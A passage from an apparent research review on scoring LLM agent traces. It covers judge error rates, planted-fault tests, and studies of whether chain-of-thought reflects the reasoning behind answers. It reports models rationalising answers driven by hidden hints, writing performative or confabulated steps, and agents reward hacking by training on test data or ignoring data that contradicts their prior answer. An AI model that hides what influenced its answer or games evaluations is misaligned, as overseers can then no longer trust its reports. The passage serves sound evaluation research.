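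Comparisons between agents are safer if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them, but they may differ. Suppose two agents each make errors in 20% of their steps. The judge described above reports 25% for one of them. The other writes more vaguely, so the judge catches only 70% of its errors, wrongly flags 5% of its sound steps, and reports 18%. Ríos-García and colleagues took an additional risk by using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label traces from three models, including itself. If it labels traces in its own style more or less strictly than others, the comparison between models is biased.

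LLM judges may also look more dependable in validation studies than they are in use. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues) found that their scores correlate poorly with human judgments when the systems they compare perform similarly. Developers often need to compare similar systems, such as two versions of the same agent.

### Testing judges with planted faults

Researchers can measure a judge's errors more directly by planting the faults themselves. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces REFLECT, a set of 472 pairs made from research agents' traces and reports. In each pair, a language model edited one step or passage to add a particular fault. Two annotators checked that the fault was present only in the edited version, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.86. The faults were in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, its use of tools in 132 and its final report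 in 200.

In one trace, the agent had results from a dark-matter experiment called XENONnT and sensibly moved on to another, PandaX-4T. In the edited version, the agent searches for XENONnT again. Another edit adds a made-up Congressional Budget Office study to an agent's notes on tax rates. The added text interrupts the phrase "U.S. federal taxes" and breaks the sentence, so a careful reader should notice it.

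The judge scores each version separately, and succeeds if it gives the original a higher score. These are the success rates for some of the judges:

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

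No judge's overall success rate exceeded 55% in any of the three categories. Because ties count as misses, a rate near 50% doesn't mean that a judge did no better than a coin toss. Suppose a judge prefers the original in 45 of 100 pairs, prefers the faulty version in 10 and gives equal scores in the other 45. Its success rate is 45%, but it is right in 82% of the pairs where it has a preference. Another judge could have the same success rate but give no ties and prefer the faulty version in 55 pairs. Qwen3-32B had a success rate of zero on 140 reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it gave ties nearly every time, since random preferences would have been right far more often.

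Ties are likely because the scoring is coarse. The judge gives the whole trace a whole-number mark from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities, then averages the marks. One bad step in a long trace usually counts as detected only if it lowers at least one of those marks by a full point. Some faults are arguably too minor for that. For example, one edit to a report only changed "admits" to "admit", and a judge could notice this without thinking the report deserved a lower mark.

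The strict rule is still reasonable when the scores are used to filter or rank traces, since a fault that doesn't change the score can't affect the ranking. But the success rates don't show how often the judges would have found the faults if asked about them directly. SeekBench asks its judge directly about each step, so REFLECT's figures aren't estimates of that judge's error rate.

Judges did much better when they scored one step at a time. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 improved from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. The task was easier than it would be in practice, however, because the judge received the altered step and didn't have to find it. An evaluator who doesn't know where the fault is must check every step, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it will flag at least one step in 87% of flawless 40-step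 traces.

The judges did best when they compared the two versions side by side and wrote out their reasoning first, although this was also among the most expensive methods. They succeeded less often when they had to pick the original from a group that included four to seven faulty versions. Side-by-side comparison can help someone choose between two drafts, but it doesn't help in scoring an ordinary trace, which has no clean copy to compare it with.

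*Time to REFLECT* gives good reason not to trust a single overall score for a long trace, though newer models may be better judges, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

### Repeated scoring and an outside audit

Shi and colleagues tested whether Open-Endedness Bench gives the same scores twice. When the same judge scored a research agent's record again, the median change was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a different judge, it was 0.08. These medians cover both the competence scores and the measures of working style. The average changes for the competence scores are less reassuring:

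| What changed | Evidence | Experiment | Revision | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: same record and judge | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| The judge | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| The run: same model and task | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| The model | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Scoring the same record again changed the revision score by 0.16 on average, while switching to a different model changed it by 0.25, so much of an apparent difference between two models' revision scores could be noise. Changing the judge affected the evidence score about as much as changing the model did. That comparison is rough, because the row for a different judge includes only ten records for evidence and two for revision, and it comes from chip-design tasks, while the other rows come from language-model training tasks.

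Repeated scoring can't reveal a consistent mistake, because a judge that always misreads the same kind of step will give stable scores. The best check in the study is therefore a comparison with outside auditors, who had checked 90 of the training runs for cheating (training on test questions or using a forbidden model). Without seeing the auditors' rulings, the judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs that they considered cheating. It had no way to catch the other run because the script that prepared the training data was missing from the record.

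The judge also flagged 13 runs that had not been ruled cheating, more than half of the 23 it flagged. Some of these may be false alarms, but the benchmark checks for more kinds of cheating than the auditors did, such as repeating the same training recipe with different random seeds and keeping the best score. The audit is good evidence that the judge rarely misses serious cheating that is visible in the record, but weak evidence about false alarms. It doesn't test the scores for evidence, experiments or revision.

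### Better ways to use LLM judges

Open-Endedness Bench never asks its judge to grade a whole trace. A program also checks every passage the judge quotes and discards the item unless the quotation matches the record exactly. This prevents the judge from inventing evidence, but the judge could still misread the record, for example by accurately quoting "Born in Tartu" from a page about the wrong Maren.

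The judge also answers narrow questions, such as whether two statements mean the same thing, and a program does the counting. People can check these answers more easily than an overall mark of 3 out of 5. The method needs a median of 652 calls to the judge for each run. The audit tested the complete method, so it doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed.

For each narrow question, the program takes the majority of three votes. If each vote is right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But all three votes come from the same model, so voting mainly reduces random errors. If the model misunderstands a question in the same way every time, the majority will be wrong too.

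Wang, Singh and colleagues tested a more elaborate panel on the mathematics solutions. Each judge first lists the errors independently. Another model call then merges the lists, or the judges debate them under a moderator who can't see the original solution. Their score combines the share of wrong steps a judge flags with the share of correct steps it accepts. A panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, beating Gemini by about 12 points. The panel cost 8% to 16% as much as Opus.

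The panel was three copies of the same model, so a panel can help even when its judges are not varied. Combining their findings helped mostly by catching errors that a single judge had missed. But GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, compared with about 82 for the panel, so using a better judge can help more than adding judges. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because annotators can usually tell whether a step is wrong. It is less clear that a debate would help with a label such as "clear evidence".

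Another way to test a label is to see whether it helps someone fix the work. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a model retry 877 contest solutions in which the panel had found a fault. When they told the model only which steps were faulty, 71.2% of the new answers were correct, compared with 76.2% when they added the panel's explanation and its rating of each fault's severity. The panel's comments therefore contained useful information about what had gone wrong, which agreement between judges could not have shown.

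## Whether the written trace is the reasoning

A model may have reached its answer in a way that its written trace doesn't describe. This is a more basic problem for trace scoring than labelling errors, because better judges can reduce those errors, but the problem would remain even if every label were correct.

### Valid, grounded and faithful steps

A step is valid if it is correct and follows from what comes before it. It is grounded if the evidence the agent has retrieved supports its factual content. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

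Suppose the opera agent has found the biography ("Born in Riga, Latvia, Maren trained in Vienna") and answers "Latvia". It might have written any of these steps just before answering:

| Written step | What produced the answer | Valid | Grounded | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maren was born in Riga, Latvia, so the country is Latvia. | The biography | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Riga is the capital of Latvia, so the country is Latvia. | A memory of Maren's nationality | Yes | No | No |
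| Maren trained in Vienna, so the country is Latvia. | A memory of Maren's nationality | No | Yes | No |
| "Maren" sounds Latvian, so the country is Latvia. | The sound of the name | No | No | Yes |

All four get full marks for final-answer accuracy. An evaluator can judge validity and groundedness from the trace, but judging faithfulness requires other evidence because the trace doesn't contain the information in the table's second column.

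### The objection to scoring traces

1. A score for reasoning steps describes the text of those steps.
2. The text may not reflect what produced the answer.
3. So the score may not describe the reasoning that produced the answer.

The conclusion follows, but its importance depends on how often the text differs from the actual reasoning. The text may have no effect on the answer, as when an agent that remembered "Latvia" all along would give the same answer if someone deleted its written reasoning. Or the text may affect the answer but misrepresent how the agent reached it. If a user remarks that Maren is surely Latvian, the agent might write down only the evidence for Latvia, base its answer on that evidence, and never mention the user.

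Turpin and colleagues (2023) produced early evidence that models' written reasoning can be misleading. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that they compared similar prompts that differed in a biasing feature, which changed the models' answers but never appeared in their reasoning. One such feature was the order of multiple-choice options. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that reordering the options cut accuracy by up to 36%, and that the models rationalised whichever answer they had picked.

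Lanham and colleagues (2023) looked for written reasoning that had no effect on the answer. They cut reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted errors, and the answer often stayed the same. Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints in the prompts of newer reasoning models, and the rate at which the models acknowledged relying on a hint was often below 20%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had made up a plausible argument for an answer it had been given.

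### When the answer comes before the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models settle on an answer before their text reveals it. They used two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of a trace. The first was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activations. The second was to interrupt the model and make it answer at once. The third was to have a different language model read the text so far and judge whether it had reached an answer.

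On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the model reading the text caught up much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measure this gap with a "performativity rate", the average difference in how fast the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rise. A rate near 0 means they rise together.

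| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A model that is confident early may still be reasoning in the rest of the text, just as a person may suspect the right answer immediately and still check the alternatives. But some traces are hard to interpret as checking. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% from the start and never changed.

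In another trace, about the output of a line of Python code, the model was leaning towards one answer until it noted that the question specified Python 3. Its text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues conclude that backtracking and reconsideration mostly reflect real uncertainty. They write in their abstract that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. That is too strong, because the moments still made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe's confidence was high throughout, compared with 4.5% in most traces.

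*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison step by step, with nine smaller open-weight models and seven benchmarks. At each step, the researchers estimated the probability that the model's internal state assigned to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the answer had appeared in the text by that step. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps.

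Li and colleagues found that 58.0% of the mismatches they detected were "confabulated steps", where the model kept writing but the internal signal hardly moved. They report that the committed answer never changed during such steps in the 314 cases they examined, but this is close to true by definition. Their experiments are better evidence. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, and cutting a trace off at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Much of this text evidently had no effect on the answer, though some of it could still be real checking, because a check that confirms a correct answer doesn't change it.

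Readers would struggle to notice any of this from the text. When three language models classified the mismatches from the text alone, they agreed well with each other but put 82% of the cases they inspected in a different category, premature convergence. Judges can therefore label a trace consistently and still miss what the internal signal shows.

### When a wrong step changes the answer

If the text matters, an error in it should affect the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. In a school mathematics problem, for example, they might change a 2 to a 7. This is how often the model went on to give a wrong answer:

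| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the written reasoning mattered more on tasks that were harder for them. The kind of error doesn't explain this, because changing a number misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics but 64.5% on a set of harder arithmetic problems. Some of the figures for hard reasoning are probably too high. In a random sample of BIG-Bench Hard cases, human annotators found that the error had carried through in 24%, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The annotators' figure was still higher than the 15% they found for MMLU and the 0% for GSM8K.

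A low rate is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored its text or may have read it and fixed the mistake. Jia and Mu tried to tell these cases apart using a language model as a judge, but the share it classified as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. Even a model that ignores one bad step might be using the others. If its text contains "12 + 3 = 17" and it continues with 15, it may still have taken the 12 and the 3 from the text.

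The test also measures only whether the text affects the answer. As Jia and Mu point out, a trace could accurately describe a computation inside the model even if changing its words had no effect on the answer.

### Answers that the trace can't explain

Sometimes the text of a trace doesn't account for the answer. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a long sequence and examined 697 traces with wrong answers. In 434 of them (62%), the answer couldn't be derived from the visible reasoning. Some traces described a counting method without counting, and some stated a number at the start and then "verified" it. Others contradicted the final answer or broke off.

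Dai and Fan also looked at 80 correct answers for sequences longer than the model could usually count, and 30 of the traces contained no count. In one trace, the model gave up its tally at 93, wrote that it had no precise way to check, and settled on 198, which was right. Scoring this trace step by step would give it little credit, even though something in the model had produced the correct number.

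Counting identical items is an extreme case, because the model can't tell from a note such as "50 so far" which item it had reached. Reasoning did not change the median length that models could count, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Some traces were also the provider's paraphrases of hidden reasoning, so a missing count may have been dropped in the paraphrasing. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of how often reasoning and answers fail to match in general.

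### Leaving a cue out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any written explanation leaves things out. They gave three small models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention it, in line with earlier studies.

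Replacing the reasoning in those traces with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. So some of the traces that hid the hint were still affecting the answer, though many others were not.

A further experiment separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the text. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning the model writes in response. For each question, the effects are

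$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a 10% probability without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving out the hint but supplying the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the probability from 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in every small model and dataset they tested, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

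This is good evidence that the text contributed to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model chose that answer. If the model wrote a scientific argument for A because a professor favoured A, the argument contributes to the answer but misleads the reader about why the model chose it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and measured the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint. For one model with the professor hint, this reached nearly 90% with 16 traces, which they take as a sign that the silence often comes from limited space. But if each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the result would be

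$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A model could therefore reach that figure while leaving the hint out of 87% of its traces. For two subtler hints, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava argue that chance mentions would have produced similar growth for every hint, but a hint with a 0.5% chance of appearing in each trace would have only an 8% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. An evaluator normally has one trace to score, so it helps little that another trace might have been more complete.

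### Tasks that need the text

Another reply is that the text can't be mere decoration if the model needs it to solve the problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treating written reasoning as a scratchpad for problems that require memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of its own thinking. METR asks whether the text contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, a lower standard than requiring it to report everything that influenced the answer.

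Dai and Fan had models track objects through a series of swaps, where a model can write down the current positions after each swap. Turning on reasoning improved 12 of 13 models, and the median model could handle histories 4.6 times as long. In one model, the researchers also replaced part of the internal state with the state from a different history, which pushed its immediate answers towards that history. When the model reasoned in writing first, it reread the swaps and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases, so the written work did something that the internal state alone had not done.

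However, even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a difficult problem, the text may not reveal when it found the answer. Li and colleagues found that the internal signal and the text tended to agree less on benchmarks where written reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). The result depended heavily on one planning benchmark, ProsQA, and a rank-based version of the correlation wasn't statistically significant. Their threshold for counting a model as committed to an answer is also low. With two possible answers, a model that gives the correct one a 40% chance counts as committed to it.

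Researchers haven't settled how model size affects reliance on written reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model depended on the text more than smaller or larger models did. Boppana and colleagues could also read the final answer earlier in larger models. But *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their steps more. Model size is therefore a poor guide to whether a trace matters, and the difficulty of the task for the model is probably a better one.

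### Reporting faithfulness beside the score

Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces are often unfaithful, but they would measure this rather than give up on traces. They recommend reporting both the step validity rate, which is the average share of valid steps in a trace, and the verified solution rate, which is the share of traces in which every step is valid. If one five-step trace is fully valid and another has a single invalid step, the step validity rate is 90% and the verified solution rate is 50%.

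To measure faithfulness, they propose changing steps that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as expected. If $F_j$ is the share of edits to trace $j$ that have the expected effect, the intervention faithfulness rate is the average over all $N$ traces:

$$\text{IFR} = \frac{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_N}{N}$$

If three of four edits to one trace work as expected and one of two edits to another does, the rate is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625.

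Publishing this figure next to a trace score would be an improvement, because a high trace score means much less if the text does not affect the answer. But the rate penalises models that catch mistakes. If an evaluator changes the name in "The composer is Ilse Maren", a careful agent might reread the programme note, restore the right name and still answer "Latvia". The edit would then count as evidence of unfaithfulness, although the agent had used its trace well.

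A high rate doesn't rule out a misleading account either. In the professor example, editing the scientific argument might reliably change the answer, so the trace would score well even though it left out the professor's influence. Evaluators can test for a specific influence by adding or removing it, as the hint experiments do, but only if they have thought of it. Training can also change how closely the text and the answer are linked, so a rate measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

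### What an agent did and what it wrote

The objection applies to the agent's stated reasons, but not to search queries, tool calls and returned documents, which record events. If the log contains the query "Ilse Maren composer birthplace" and the biography it returned, the search happened, whatever the model was computing at the time.

The objection that a written trace may not be the model's reasoning applies fully to SeekBench's Reasoning Quality Index, which depends on the written steps. It applies less to the scores for recovery and evidence-aligned answering, which depend on what the searches returned and when the agent answered. An agent that wrote no reasoning could still receive these two scores.

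Events can also expose a false statement in the reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues suggest replaying tool calls to check whether an agent's account of its situation fits what it did. The chemistry agent that said it was looking at a list of candidates, then simulated a molecule that wasn't on it, would fail this check. Actions can even hint at unstated reasons. If the opera agent searches for "Ilse Maren Riga" before any page has mentioned Riga, it probably already had the city in mind.

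Valid and grounded steps are still useful to a reader who wants an argument for the answer, even if they don't show how the model reached it. The reader can check a proof, or check a claim about Maren's birthplace against the biography, without knowing what produced the text. A developer who wants to predict what the agent will do next time also needs to know whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer.

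The record of events shows that the model received the biography before it answered "Latvia", but not that the answer depended on the biography.

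## Whether the answer depends on the evidence

An evaluator can test whether the opera agent's answer depended on the biography by changing the biography and running the agent again. Zhang and Li argue that evaluators need this kind of test because no score computed from a single run can establish that an answer depends on the evidence. They tried this approach on agents that answer biology questions by analysing data files.

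### Two agents with the same trace

Their argument applies to any run in which an agent receives some evidence, leaves a trace and gives an answer. Two agents could take the same actions, get the same results and write the same words on that evidence, and differ only in what they would do with other evidence. If the biography gave Tartu, Estonia, as the birthplace, the first agent would answer "Estonia" and the second would still answer "Latvia". An evaluator who has only the original run receives the same trace and answer from both agents, so any scoring rule must give them the same score. But only the first agent's answer depends on the evidence, so the score can't show whether an answer depends on the evidence.

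The argument is valid, but it only rules out certainty. It requires only that the second agent be possible, and such an agent could still be rare. Suppose that half of an agent's correct answers depend on the evidence, and that the agent quotes the decisive passage in 80% of those answers and 40% of its other correct answers. A quotation then raises the probability that a correct answer depends on the evidence from 50% to 67%.

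The same reasoning limits what reruns can prove, since two agents could respond the same way to one edit and differently to the next. A rerun is also a new run, so the agent might reach the same answer by a different route.

There is evidence that a model's explanations do help to predict its behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make simple predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

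$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it should avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

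Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Would this change your answer?*, which covered more varied behaviour, much of it from real chatbot conversations. They trained models to explain their own behaviour, and the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. A reader can therefore use a trace to judge how likely an answer is to depend on the evidence, but how much weight to give the trace varies with the model and the task.

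### How the edited data work

Zhang and Li's questions concern single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each of many individual cells. For each question, they first chose a statistic that determines which answer the data support, and registered it before running the tests. They then made three edited versions of the data:

- The null version leaves the evidence intact but shuffles the cells and genes and renames identifiers.
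- The withdrawn version removes the evidence for the correct answer.
- The reversed version makes the data support a different answer.

The researchers recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file, so they passed every file, including the originals, through the same program to hide the editing. Each agent then worked on each version separately, with the same prompt and no web access.

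One question about a study of the human hamstring tendon asks which gene marked endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells.

| Version | Edit | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 |
| Null | Shuffle and rename | PECAM1 |
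| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | None |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 |

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the share of runs that are correct on the original data and also respond properly to the withdrawn and reversed versions. If $a$ is the agent's answer, $c^*$ the correct answer and $c'$ the answer that the reversed data support, then

$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\bigl[a_{\text{original}} = c^* \ \text{and}\ (a_{\text{withdrawn}} \neq a_{\text{original}} \ \text{or the agent flags}) \ \text{and}\ a_{\text{reversed}} = c'\bigr]$$

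An agent flags by stating that the data don't support an answer. A stricter variant requires a flag on the withdrawn data, so changing the answer isn't enough.

Sixteen sets of runs on the hamstring question gave these results:

| Runs | Original | Withdrawn | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by Claude Haiku 4.5 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a flag | PAX7 |
| 2 by GPT-5.6-Terra | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
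| 11 others | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

Accuracy is 16/16, but only Haiku's three runs meet all the conditions, so EGA is 3/16, or 19%. In one of the other runs, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the data and chose it anyway as "the only option left". In a third run, GPT-5.6-Terra kept PECAM1 on the reversed data. The same model can evidently treat the same evidence differently between runs, so EGA is better read as a measure of an agent's tendencies than of a particular answer.

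### Results on 18 questions

The Claude models were 95% accurate on the original data and 83% accurate with no data at all. Their EGA was 41%.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Reversals followed | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
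| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Chance doesn't explain the changed answers, because null edits altered answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest EGA, partly because it sometimes changed its answer when data was withdrawn, without flagging that evidence was missing. Under the strict variant, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

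The withdrawal condition can penalize an agent that uses the data sensibly. Deleting PECAM1 removes the evidence for that option but not the evidence against the other three, so an agent can reasonably pick PECAM1 after checking the other genes and finding that none of them fits. It might accurately report that the data "partially" support its answer, but Zhang and Li don't count this as a flag. Roughly one in five correct Claude runs fitted this pattern, keeping the answer when the evidence was deleted but following the reversal. The share of reversals followed, 61% for the Claude models, is therefore a better guide than EGA to how often their answers tracked the data.

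The multiple-choice format also partly explains why the models gave the original answer on withdrawn data. In 35% of runs on withdrawn data, the Claude models said the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer, which the benchmark marked correct. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the models chose it in 57% of runs on withdrawn data and never on the original data. The new option cut the share of runs on withdrawn data in which the original answer was marked correct from 77% to 31%.

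To find out whether the models' knowledge of biology was getting in the way, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless identifiers in ten of the tasks. These are the results for the Claude models:

| | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Reversals followed | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

The models could therefore analyse the reversed data, but something about the gene names had stopped them from accepting the result. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) report consistent results in *Search-G1* for models that know less. They replaced the fact that gave the answer in the text a search agent had retrieved. Agents built on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters kept their old answer in only about 3% to 9% of the runs that were originally correct. On one of the two datasets in this test, the underlying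 models could answer only 14% and 21% of questions from memory.

### Judges that reward the old answer

Zhang and Li also tested whether LLM judges notice when an answer ignores the data. They changed the evidence and let the agent produce a new trace, whereas some tests plant a fault in the trace itself. The judges received the question, the original answer key, a shortened trace and the answer, but were not told that the data had been edited.

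The researchers measured how often a run that followed the reversed data scored higher than one that didn't, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 would mean no preference. The value was 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.10 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 0.11 for the benchmark's own score, so all three strongly favoured answers that ignored the reversal. When the researchers told the judges that matching the key wasn't enough and that unsupported answers must score low, the values rose to 0.83 for Opus and 0.73 for GPT-5.6-Sol.

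This was a hard test for the judges because their answer key was wrong for the reversed data. Exact-match scoring is bound to fail in that case. The LLM judges could have done better, since the trace contained the agent's results, but they gave more weight to the key. In one run on withdrawn data, Sonnet reported that the relevant gene was missing and that its answer was based partly on prior knowledge. The Opus judge gave this run 6 out of 10 with the ordinary instructions and 2 with the stricter ones.

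An answer key can also conflict with the data without any editing. Of the 193 questions in the benchmark, Zhang and Li found 22 that a single statistic could decide, then dropped four of them because the original data didn't support the key. In one, the leading options were tied, and in another, the gene was missing from the files. In the other two, the data supported a different option from the key, so an agent that followed the data would have lost marks.

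### When an agent should distrust the data

Zhang and Li say that EGA doesn't penalise prior knowledge, because it requires only that an agent's answer remain responsive to the evidence. That is true for an agent that knows the usual answer and sets it aside when the data disagree, but EGA does penalise an agent that gives its knowledge more weight than the data, even when it has good reason to.

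One question was which cells express the rod opsin gene, RHO. Rods and cones are the light-sensitive cells of the eye, and RHO is well known to be active in rods. In the reversed version, Sonnet found far more RHO activity in cones. It concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods". Under EGA this is a failure, but Sonnet was right that the column had a problem, because the researchers had altered it. The question's wording also gave Sonnet a strong reason to expect rods.

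How much an agent should trust surprising data depends on how sure it was beforehand. Suppose that one dataset in 100 has the relevant labels swapped. An agent that is 99.9% sure that RHO belongs to rods, and then finds it in cones, should compare two explanations:

$$\frac{P(\text{rods} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{cones} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{0.999 \times 0.01}{0.001 \times 0.99} \approx 10$$

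It should still be about 91% sure of rods. If it had started only 70% sure, the same data should reduce its confidence in rods to about 2%.

Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology. They reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. They add that agents followed reversals only slightly more often (67%) when the changes looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types.

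The second reply is weaker than it seems. The Claude models did average 67% on the seven questions about the numbers or proportions of cells, but they followed about 93% of the reversals on five of these questions and none on the other two, one of which has a second defensible analysis. They mostly followed the data when the reversal was biologically ordinary. However, they followed only 17% of reversals on two questions about which genes become more active in particular conditions. Those facts seem less well established than the link between RHO and rods, so reasonable distrust probably doesn't explain every case.

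The fault described in the first reply is real, because an agent that overrules the data should tell the user. But the agents did express some doubt. They reported that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer, compared with 84% of those that followed the reversal.

The opposite failure, following the evidence uncritically, can be dangerous. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took questions about clinical trials and replaced the real treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, a mismatched drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly drew whatever conclusion the altered reports supported. Even when a prompt encouraged scepticism, each model's share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on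 average. A model that endorses mustard gas as a treatment because an altered report supports it is responding to the evidence but not reasoning well.

Researchers disagree about how to score an agent that keeps a true answer when the evidence is false. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tool with a language model that writes a new page for each query. When every page contained false facts, GPT-5-mini on medium effort still answered 60% of questions from HotpotQA correctly. Agents answered almost no questions correctly on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions they usually can't answer from memory. The researchers say that correct answers in these conditions may mean that the agent is robust to bad evidence or that the benchmark was in the training data.

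Their reliability score gives full credit for these answers, and partial credit for declining to answer when the evidence is poor. EGA gives no credit for keeping the true answer after a reversal. Which measure to use depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know what a new dataset contains needs an agent that reports what the data show, whereas someone who wants the truth about rods needs one that can recognise a bad dataset. An agent could meet both needs by stating what the data show, whether it believes them and why, but it can't do this in a single multiple-choice answer.

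### How far the results extend

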